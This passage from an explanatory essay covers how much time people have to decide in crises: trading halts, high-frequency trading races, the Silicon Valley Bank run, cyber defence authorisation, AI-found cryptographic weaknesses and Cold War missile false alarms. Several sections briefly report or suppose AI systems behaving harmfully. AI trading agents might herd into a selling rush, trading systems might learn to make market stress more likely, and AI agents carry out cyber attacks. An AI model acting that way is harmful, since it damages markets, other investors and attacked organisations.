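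Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* quotes a New York Stock Exchange spokesperson as saying, after the first halt, that it had given investors "additional time to absorb information". The extra time probably helped little that morning. The bad news about the virus and a collapse in oil prices had come over the weekend, and E-mini prices had already fallen as far as the overnight rules allowed, so investors had been thinking about it for hours. Fifteen minutes would have helped much more in the flash crash, when hardly anyone knew why prices were falling. The mutual fund's staff could have used the time to find out what their own program was doing.

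### Why exchanges reward the fastest trader

Trading halts are for emergencies, but traders race each other all day. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that a flaw in the design of exchanges causes this race. Exchanges accept orders at any moment and process them one at a time, in order of arrival, so even when several firms see the same news at the same instant, one firm's order is processed first.

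Suppose a market maker, a firm that makes money by constantly offering to buy and sell, has offered to sell shares at £10.01. News then raises their value to £10.05. The market maker tries to withdraw the offer while five rivals try to accept it. If all six firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-six chance of being first. Otherwise, a rival makes 4p a share at the market maker's expense. To cover these losses, the market maker has to offer everyone slightly worse prices.

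A firm that becomes even a few millionths of a second faster than the others wins every time, so all six have a reason to buy faster equipment. Once they have all bought it, they have all paid for it and none has an advantage. Aster and Birch were in a similar position when each director approved mines on sight. In the decade before 2021, traders went from measuring these races in thousandths of a second to millionths or even billionths. They have built microwave links between cities and rented space on the roofs of exchanges.

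Ordinary market data leave out orders that arrived too late, so they do not show the races between trading firms. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) obtained the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages for nine weeks in 2015, including the failed ones. They looked for races by finding moments when some firms succeeded in taking or withdrawing an offer and others failed.

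The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

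An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders 0.0053% of the value of each trade, or about 50p on £10,000. The total cost of trading immediately was a little over 0.03%, so ending the races would cut it by about 17%. Extending the estimate to stock markets worldwide gives about $5 billion a year, but this is a long extrapolation from one exchange. Budish and colleagues had earlier estimated that a single type of race, between S&P 500 futures and funds that track the index, was worth about $75 million a year. The same kind of trade carried the flash crash from the futures market into shares.

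Electronic trading has also saved investors a great deal of money by replacing people on exchange floors with computers. Aquilina and colleagues accept this, but they object to the race for the last few microseconds, which yields little except an earlier place in the queue.

### How speed bumps and batch auctions remove the reward

IEX, a US stock exchange, sends incoming orders through a long coil of optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Its computers receive prices from other exchanges without that delay. When a share's price changes elsewhere, IEX can update orders tied to the market price before a fast trader's order emerges from the coil. An offer at a fixed price gets less protection, since a request to withdraw it has to travel through the same coil.

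An exchange could instead delay only the orders that accept an offer, which would give market makers more time to withdraw old prices. But an ordinary investor might then accept an offer and find it gone. Regulators have had to rule on several speed-bump proposals, and Aquilina and colleagues report no broad consensus among them on what the rules should be.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges hold auctions at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and treat all orders that arrive between auctions as simultaneous. In the earlier example, the market maker could withdraw its £10.01 offer at any time before the next auction. Being 5 microseconds slower than its rivals would matter only if the news arrived in a particular 5-microsecond stretch near the end of the interval, which has a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening.

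Suppose the market maker does miss the auction. Its five rivals all want the share, but none can win by being first, so they have to outbid one another. The price rises towards £10.05, so the market maker receives nearly what the share is worth and the rivals have almost nothing to gain from being faster.

In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues also argue that batching would make very brief crashes less likely. Market makers who no longer fear losing these races could offer to trade more shares, so a large order would move the price less. Batching would also give exchanges' computers a moment to catch up, whereas continuous trading is designed as if they were infinitely fast.

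One obstacle to batch auctions is that US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. If one exchange held auctions while the others traded continuously, anyone who wanted an immediate trade could go elsewhere, and traders would keep racing there. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast data feeds and space for traders' computers close to their own, so they may not be eager to make speed worthless.

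The Taiwan Stock Exchange is the best-known large market to have given up batch auctions. It used them for years, eventually holding one every five seconds, and switched to continuous trading in March 2020. A big stock market can evidently run on batch auctions, though its managers may still prefer continuous trading. Taiwan is a loose test of the proposal by Budish and colleagues, because its intervals were 50 times as long as the proposed tenth of a second. The switch also came in the same month as the four American halts, so the effects of the new rules are hard to separate from those of the pandemic.

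### How much time each method gives people

IEX's delay and a tenth-of-a-second auction are both too short to give anyone time to think. A chess grandmaster needs 650 milliseconds to recognise checkmate, which is long enough for six auctions, or for an order to pass through IEX's coil more than 1,800 times.

A halt can give people time to think, but less than its full length. If detection, briefing and carrying out an order take eight minutes in total, as in the example at the start, a 15-minute halt leaves seven minutes to think. A five-minute pause in a single share ends before the briefing is over. Software can shorten some of those steps, but a five-minute pause mainly gives traders and their programs a chance to send new orders.

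Halts have also become shorter. The first trigger in 1988 stopped trading for an hour. The exchanges cut this to 30 minutes in 1996, partly because better technology let them process a flood of orders faster, and since 2012 the halt has lasted 15 minutes. Computers can clear a backlog much faster than they could in 1988, but investors don't read or consult one another four times as fast, so they can do less of both before trading resumes.

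Batch auctions and halts differ mostly in how long they make traders wait. An exchange that held one auction an hour would give everybody time to think between trades, but they would have to wait up to an hour to buy or sell. Most investors would probably find that too long on an ordinary day.

Shorter delays could still help people indirectly. When microseconds decide who trades first, a firm has a reason to remove any safety check that slows its orders. If being a millisecond late were no disadvantage, the firm could have its software test each order against a limit, as Knight Capital failed to do, and still compete.

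AI trading agents might make halts work better or worse. During a 15-minute halt, an agent that can read the news and a company's accounts in seconds could work out a reasonable price and use it to trade in the reopening auction. The same agent could be good at predicting halts, and would then sell earlier to avoid being caught in one. If many firms used similar agents, each instructed to protect its owner's money, a small fall might set off a rush to sell like the one in China in 2016.

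### What a workable halt needs

A halt has to cover every place where people can trade. The 2010 pause left some markets open. The 2020 halts covered them all, although trading in Chicago stopped a minute later. Coordination is difficult even within one country. According to the law firm Katten, the SEC's staff found that exchanges still lacked a uniform approach in August 2015. In Subrahmanyam's model, even when a halt covers both a main market and a smaller one, traders who fear it may move to the smaller market beforehand and make prices there more volatile.

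People also have to agree on the trigger in advance, because they are unlikely to agree while prices are collapsing. After the 1987 crash, a presidential task force argued for planned halts, saying that markets would otherwise stop through "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The US exchanges have since rewritten their triggers several times, usually after a halt that seemed unnecessary or a crash that didn't trigger one. Under a 2022 SEC order, they review the rules whenever the market falls 5%. They can work by trial and error because the harm from each mistake is limited to a bad day's trading.

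The halt must bind everyone, because a trader who wants to stop selling may not dare to while others continue. Once the exchange stops matching orders, no one gains by ignoring the halt, so traders don't need to trust their rivals or even know who they are.

A halt also requires a plan for restarting trading. US exchanges reopen each share with an auction, and in August 2015 trading paused repeatedly when auctions did not produce stable prices. Since October 2020, E-mini trading has resumed five minutes before share trading, so that investors have a price for the whole market as a guide when they bid for individual shares.

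Finally, a halt must do little harm. Most people who want to sell a share can wait 15 minutes, and the company keeps making its products. Some sellers cannot wait, such as a fund that has to raise cash that day, and a longer halt affects more of them. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) likens a spiral of falling share prices to a bank run and describes circuit breakers as the standard tool for containing such a spiral. A comparable halt at a bank would freeze withdrawals, and many customers would need that money to pay wages and rent.

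## Bank runs and cyber attacks: deciding in advance

Hospitals and banks cannot stop operating for long in an emergency. When depositors rush to withdraw money or attackers start stealing data, someone may have to respond faster than a committee can meet, so it helps to decide in advance what to do.

### Silicon Valley Bank's last two days

A bank invests or lends most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. In a *bank run*, customers withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California served technology start-ups, and government insurance did not cover about 94% of its deposits. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022.

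On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Venture capital firms urged the start-ups they had funded to move their money. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on Friday. The two sums together were about 85% of its deposits, according to the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). When Washington Mutual failed in 2008, customers took 16 days to withdraw $19 billion.

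AI had no known part in this. People spread the alarm through messages and social media and moved their money online.

| When | What happened | What supervisors could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday evening | SVB announced its loss | Press the bank to get more bonds ready to borrow against |
| Thursday, business hours | $42 billion left | Lend against the bonds and loans SVB had already pledged |
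| Thursday night | SVB was almost $1 billion overdrawn | Search for more assets to lend against |
| Friday morning | Requests for about $100 billion more arrived | Close the bank or let its payments fail |
| Saturday and Sunday | The bank was shut | Look for a buyer, guarantee deposits, set up emergency lending |

By Thursday, supervisors were relying on the *discount window*, the Federal Reserve's standing offer to lend to banks that pledge assets as security. SVB had pledged only about $5 billion. If customers withdrew the $42 billion evenly over ten hours, a loan of that size would have covered a little over an hour of withdrawals. The bank owned many more bonds, but other institutions held them, and it had not practised moving them. Federal Reserve staff worked with the bank overnight to find more security. On Friday morning they learned how much customers were trying to withdraw, and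 California's regulator closed the bank before noon New York time.

The weekend then gave officials about two days to decide what to do. American regulators often close failing banks on a Friday for this reason. On Sunday evening officials announced that all depositors would get their money back, and the Federal Reserve opened a new lending programme for other banks. But some markets now trade through the weekend. USDC, a digital token meant to be worth a dollar, dropped below 90 cents on Saturday because its issuer had $3.3 billion stuck at SVB.

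Speed was only part of the reason SVB failed. In 2021, supervisors found serious weaknesses in its plans for a cash shortage, and 31 of their findings were still unresolved when it failed. They had more than a year in which they could have ordered the bank to pledge more bonds and rehearse borrowing.

### Lending that starts automatically

Suppose a bank owes its customers $100. It has $20 in cash and loans that will eventually bring in $85 but would fetch only $60 if sold today. The bank can pay everyone if customers are patient, but if they run, it can raise only $80 and the last customers in the queue get nothing. Each customer therefore has a reason to run if the others might. If everyone knows that the central bank will lend $80 against the loans, the bank can always find $100, and customers no longer have that reason to run.

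The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *AI financial crises* (2024) that AI could shorten crises from days or weeks to hours or minutes. When a shock hits, each financial firm has to decide whether to stay in the market or get out, and an AI system could make this decision very quickly. If it predicts that the shock will pass, it may buy and help steady prices. If it predicts a crisis, it will try to sell before everyone else. Systems trained on similar data may well reach the same conclusion at the same moment.

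In *How financial authorities best respond to AI challenges* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that central banks set up lending that starts automatically when the market meets a published condition, such as a fall in prices of a certain size. Officials would decide on the trigger, the acceptable security and the interest rate before the crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann expect the promise itself to prevent some crises. If the central bank has publicly committed to step in after a 10% fall, AI systems have no reason to use a strategy that pays off only after a 20% fall.

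The main objection is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. A bank that is sure of a loan may keep less cash. Danielsson and Uthemann accept that banks would try to exploit a badly designed facility, but they think a good one would rarely have to lend, because nobody would start a run.

The lending programme that the Federal Reserve opened after SVB failed shows how banks can game emergency support. It offered loans of up to a year at a rate that followed market interest rates. By late 2023 that rate had fallen well below what the Federal Reserve paid banks on their deposits at the central bank. A bank could borrow $1 billion at 4.9%, deposit it there at 5.4%, and make $5 million a year, even if it was in no trouble. The Federal Reserve raised the loan rate in January 2024. Officials had weeks to fix the problem, but trading software might exploit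 a badly set trigger much faster.

Automatic lending also has to distinguish a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. At the end of 2022, SVB had about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it had not yet recorded in its accounts, nearly as much as its shareholders' capital. A rule that lent against the bonds' face value would have saved the bank's customers, but it might also have kept an insolvent bank open. The Group of Thirty, a body of senior financiers and former officials, recommended in *Bank Failures and Contagion* (2024) that banks pledge enough assets in advance to cover all the deposits that could run. The central bank could then examine the assets before a run and decide how much it would lend against them.

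Official bodies have taken the danger seriously but mostly called for better monitoring and testing. The Bank of England warned in April 2025, in *Financial Stability in Focus*, that trading systems might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, reported in October 2025 that many authorities were still at an early stage of tracking how financial firms use AI. In January 2026 the British parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and other authorities for waiting to see what happened, and asked for stress tests of an AI-driven market shock. Such a test could show whether officials have time to use their existing powers, which is the main thing to know before automating those powers.

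### How much time cyber defenders have

Intruders usually start with one computer, often through a stolen password, and then move to others that hold something valuable. The security company CrowdStrike calls the time between the first break-in and that move *breakout time*. In its *2026 Global Threat Report*, the average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds.

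Writers who want to show that people are too slow tend to cite the record. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026), for example, cites the 27 seconds without mentioning that the average is about 29 minutes. If noticing the intrusion, briefing someone and disconnecting the computer take eight minutes, the average leaves 21 minutes to think. That is enough for a prepared security team during the afternoon, but perhaps not in the middle of the night.

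Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, such as an extortion gang. The median time before this handoff has also fallen, from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026*, a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. Defenders used to have most of a working day to deal with what looked like a minor infection before a more dangerous group took over.

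Mandiant also estimates that attackers first exploited newly discovered software flaws an average of seven days before the maker released a fix. Even installing a fix immediately cannot prevent attacks that happen before its release. The security firm VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws it added to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published. These figures cover only flaws that someone exploited, and attackers never use most of the flaws that researchers publish.

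AI agents are now carrying out some cyber attacks. In late November, Whitehouse (2026), chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted the centre's guidance on such incidents in *CTO at NCSC Summary*. According to the guidance, the agents used familiar weaknesses and common tools, but attacked faster, more persistently and at low cost. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had warned in August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Some of these companies sell security products, so they stand to gain from a sense of urgency. But if the weaknesses are familiar, much of the preparation is ordinary maintenance that organisations can do before an attack.

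### How advance authorisation works

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 laptops and one server that holds its patient records. Its security software can disconnect any of them within a second. The hospital has to decide which disconnections the software may make without human approval.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how to set such limits. A senior person accountable for the results decides what the software may do, and only people may change those limits. A supervisor watches the system and can stop it. The software may act alone when there is too little time for a competent review, provided the action is easy to reverse or an independent check can confirm it is correct. If an action outside the limits cannot wait for approval, the software may not take it.

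Blocking a suspicious internet address for an hour qualifies because the block expires automatically. Disconnecting an important server qualifies only if the hospital has tested a way to restore it automatically. Retraining the detection software never qualifies, because an attacker who can influence the training could teach it to ignore an attack.

Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it turns a mistake into a cost. A little arithmetic shows why this matters so much. Let C be the cost of disconnecting a healthy computer, L the loss avoided by disconnecting a compromised one, and p the chance that an alarm is real. Disconnecting is worthwhile when

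p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L)

If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs the hospital $500 in lost work and a real intrusion costs $200,000, the software should act whenever the chance of a real attack is above 0.25%. If wrongly disconnecting the records server costs $2 million in cancelled operations and an intrusion there costs $3 million, it should act only when the chance is above 40%.

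Suppose the software raises 62 alarms a month and two are real, so p is about 3%. The hospital should let it disconnect laptops, even though it will be wrong 30 times out of 31, because acting on the 60 false alarms costs $30,000 a month and acting on the two real ones saves $400,000. If alarms about the server are equally reliable, a person should decide whether to disconnect it. An automatic backup that took over within a minute would reduce C to almost nothing, and the software could then disconnect the server too.

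The software records its inputs and actions, and the hospital's supervisor later examines a sample of its decisions, including some alarms it did not act on. Ghanem argues that auditing a sample catches more errors than asking people to approve every action, because people who face hundreds of requests stop reading them. Nobody has tested the full framework, and Ghanem presents its central claims as hypotheses. The audit also comes too late for the first victim of a bad rule, so its value depends on the hospital changing the rule before it does more damage.

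### False alarms and attacks nobody foresaw

The arithmetic holds only if false alarms come one at a time. McAfee's customers had authorised its antivirus software to quarantine viruses without their approval each time, which was sensible for any single file. But on 21 April 2010, an update caused the software to misidentify a normal part of Windows XP as a virus and quarantine it. Computers around the world lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly, and some hospitals in Rhode Island turned away emergency patients without serious injuries.

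McAfee quickly withdrew the update, but many of the affected computers were offline and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one by one. Reversing an action by hand may take a minute on one laptop but days on 2,000.

A limit on the number of disconnections per hour would contain such a mistake. With a limit of 20, the software could disconnect only 1% of the hospital's laptops before it had to ask a person. But a real attack can spread to hundreds of computers within minutes, and the same limit would then slow the defence. Someone has to choose the limit in advance, without knowing whether a mistake or an attack will come first.

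Attackers can deliberately cause false alarms. If the software blocks any address that sends suspicious traffic, an attacker may be able to forge traffic that seems to come from the hospital's own laboratory, and the software will then cut the laboratory off. Navinder Sarao similarly used false orders to mislead trading programs that were working as designed.

An unfamiliar attack may not trigger an alarm. Defensive AI learns from past data what normal activity looks like, and Ghanem notes that attackers who understand this can disguise their activity or corrupt the data. In March 2026, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, attackers put malicious code into two versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source AI tool, and collected passwords from thousands of organisations before anyone noticed. A rule that allows software from an official source would not have blocked those versions.

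This makes it hard to decide how quickly to install updates. A hospital that installs every update immediately is protected sooner against known flaws, but it is among the first to receive a poisoned or faulty update. If it waits a week, other organisations may discover the problem first, but attackers get an extra week to use the old flaw. Faster attacks strengthen the case for installing at once, although they don't make the updates safer. A reasonable compromise is to try each update on a few computers first and restore them automatically if something breaks. This works better against faults that show up quickly than against code designed to stay hidden.

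### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Defenders can use AI to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to search important software for weaknesses. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) describes a critical review of the project by VulnCheck. According to the review, by November Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed, about 4% of the total, and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers.

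The maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to confirm that a flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version. If maintainers fixed the 217 flaws at a steady pace over seven months, the rest would take about 13 years at that rate. That is probably too pessimistic, because many reports were recent, some may be harmless or duplicates, and the ledger may be missing some fixes. Even so, finding flaws is no longer the slowest step.

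AI can also write patches. Ghanem reports that in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and wrote patches for 11 of them without human help. Each competition task cost about $152 on average. A maintainer still has to decide whether to trust each patch, and AI can write patches much faster than a volunteer can read them.

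Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Users then have to install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. While only the finder and the maintainer know about a flaw, they have more time, but they cannot tell how much, because someone else may find it with a similar model. If the finder sets a publication date, the maintainer at least knows the deadline, but may be unable to meet it with hundreds of other reports waiting.

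### The encryption warning of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers found them while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

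Fixing a flaw in mathematics can take much longer than fixing a flaw in a program, because someone has to invent a new method and other experts have to spend years trying to break it. In this case, experts had already done that work. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) recounts that by 2015 the US National Security Agency (NSA) was worried that future quantum computers would break the usual methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran an open process to choose replacements, known as *post-quantum* algorithms, and published the first finished standards in 2024. The new weaknesses do not affect these standards. If AI had found the same weaknesses in 2015, there would have been no agreed standard to switch to.

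The remaining decision was how fast to switch. An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). In October, NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* sets federal milestones in 2030 and 2031 and disallows the old algorithms after 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). On 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up immediately. Eight large technology companies backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their switch in the first half of 2027, instead of several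 years from now.

For some secrets even that may be too late. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they are able to, in a passage quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this problem. If a secret must stay safe for x years, the switch takes y years, and an attacker will be able to break the old encryption in z years, then some secrets will leak when

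x + y > z

If a company's contracts must stay secret for ten years and its old encryption will last another 12, the company has two years to switch to new encryption. If the switch takes four years, a contract sent just before the end must stay secret until year 14, two years after the old encryption fails. If it takes one year, the last contract sent the old way must stay secret only until year 11, which is soon enough. AI research can shorten the life of the old encryption without anyone outside the laboratory knowing, so organisations have to decide how quickly to switch without knowing their deadline. An intelligence agency with secrets to keep for 75 years is probably late already. Most people are not in that position. SMBlog gives the example of its writer's Amazon purchase history, which he does not much mind someone reading in 75 years.

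Outsiders tried to work out which algorithms were in danger. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the NSA's wording that 256-bit elliptic curves, a common family of methods, were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already recommended the same alternatives. Both advised changing to the new standards sooner.

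A separate discovery that Anthropic had published days earlier added to the confusion. It was a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two of the replacement standards. NIST (2026) examined it and remained confident in the standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes how the lack of detail about the other finding led to online fears that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the NCSC confirmed that finding was new and valid but would not name the algorithms either.

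Withholding the details makes it harder for attackers to repeat the work, which gives everyone more time to switch. But it also prevents organisations from knowing which systems to change first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. Naming the affected algorithms while keeping the methods secret seems likely to help defenders most, though attackers would learn where to look from even a name.

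The US government has also tried to slow the discoveries. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has made the AI companies stop their cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. He thinks this is unwise and will not work. The companies point out in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". If a foreign lab finds the same weakness, the halt will have delayed only the people who would have reported it.

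Switching encryption in a hurry has risks too. Otto reports that the NCSC's chief executive told organisations with sensitive data to move faster but advised a "measured approach" for most users. An engineer who replaces the encryption in a payment system over a weekend may introduce a more ordinary flaw that attackers can use immediately. Some equipment cannot switch at all. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the agency warned that devices bought today may be impossible to secure later.

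In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the move to new algorithms was already under way. That holds only while the new algorithms remain secure. Hurst therefore recommends building systems that can change algorithms again without an outage, so that nobody has to rely on one standard lasting. If AI does find a serious weakness in the replacements, people will still need time to agree on what comes next, but they won't have to replace the equipment first.

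## Nuclear false alarms and the minutes left for a decision

A president warned of incoming nuclear missiles has minutes to decide what to do, compared with the months or years an organisation has to replace its encryption, because the missiles take half an hour or less to arrive. During the Cold War, American and Soviet warning systems reported nonexistent attacks several times. People caught the mistake each time, and declassified American records show how they did it and how long it took.

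### From launch to order

Hart and Goldwater wrote in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that a Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach the US. A missile from a submarine off the coast could arrive much sooner. One 1960s American system gave only three to seven minutes' warning of such a launch, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

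Satellites pick up the heat of a rocket motor soon after launch, and radars on the ground track the missile some minutes later. Something that fools a heat sensor is unlikely to fool a radar as well. In 1980 the warnings went to four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon's command centre. Officers could call three kinds of conference. A missile display conference brought in the duty officers, a threat assessment conference added senior commanders, and a missile attack conference added the president. By October 1980 nobody had called a missile attack conference.

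Suppose detection takes one minute, assessment six, reaching and briefing the president five, and sending the order and launching the missiles eight. Against a land-based attack, that leaves

30 − (1 + 6 + 5 + 8) = 10 minutes

If a submarine's missile takes 12 minutes to arrive, the same steps take eight minutes longer than the flight, and the president has no time to think. The figures for briefing and launching are guesses, and the actual time left to decide may be shorter. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, understood that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, according to a memoir by his colleague Robert Gates. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine's missile off Oregon. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call at four in the morning. The National Security Archive's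 *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

The subtraction assumes that the president wants to fire the land-based missiles before the incoming ones destroy them, a policy known as *launch on warning*. American submarines at sea would survive an attack, so a president willing to lose the land-based missiles could wait to see whether anything exploded and then take hours to decide. The attacker determines when the missiles land, but the decision is due earlier because of the defender's own plans. If the president says nothing, the US does not launch.

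### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass attack, with more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines. A simulated attack had got into the live warning display, and the system automatically passed it on to command centres in the US, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the false alarm of November 9, 1979, to President Carter in a memo included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. They received data directly from some of the sensors as well as from NORAD, and the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes. An Air Force chronology, *November 9, 1979*, records eight minutes between the appearance of the test data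 and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way.

By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. Brown had some interest in sounding reassuring, but he wrote within two weeks of the event, in a secret memo to a president who could check his account.

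Officers needed six minutes to establish that the attack on their screens was not real. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because NORAD was using the attack software to test its computers when the simulation somehow moved to the live display. Four months of testing did not establish the cause. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote to the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

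### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that its lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At about 2:26 a.m. in Washington on 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) gives the timings.

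| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen showed 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen began to show 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles |
| 32 | The threat assessment conference ended |
| 33 | SAC ended its alert |

A real land-based missile would have landed before the conference ended. But the officers had suspected a fault almost from the start. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers changed in ways no attack would produce, and each command post saw different numbers. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed nothing. At one point the Pentagon's screen showed 220 missiles as having already landed, when none had.

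The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedures, such a conference also meant preparing for an attack. The Pacific Command's airborne command post got ready for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

SAC's crews were acting under an advance authorisation. Bombers need several minutes to get clear of their bases, so SAC started the engines even when it knew the data were doubtful. The crews could switch the engines off again, but an action that is easy to reverse may still be dangerous if a rival reacts to it first. The Soviet Union might have noticed the preparations, and journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers could respond with an alert of their own. A defence official could only say that he hoped the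 Soviets had equally good safeguards.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and SAC's crews started their engines again. SAC then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. NORAD also changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning.

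Gates tells a more alarming story, which he heard from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that 250 missiles were coming, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, while Kimball dates them to June 1980. June fits better, since that alarm began in the middle of the night and filled the screens with twos, which matches the count of 2,200. If Gates is right, the White House heard the missile count well before it heard that the duty officers doubted it.

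Historians and officials disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the US was in no way close to starting a nuclear war. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis". Both could be right, since a diplomatic crisis is much less serious than a launch. In the 18 months to June 1980, officers held 147 missile display conferences about possible threats to North America and went on to hold four threat assessment conferences.

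In one of the four alarms, in March 1980, the Soviet Union launched missiles, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The officers only needed to wait, and the conference ended five minutes later, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, according to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). But all these alarms came when nobody had much reason to expect an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same faults could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a serious confrontation, when officers would have been readier to believe them.

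### What Stanislav Petrov did in September 1983

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites on the night of 26 September 1983. The computer reported that the US had launched one missile, and then several more. Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, and the ground radars had not confirmed any. By his own later account, he decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflected off clouds as the glow of rocket motors.

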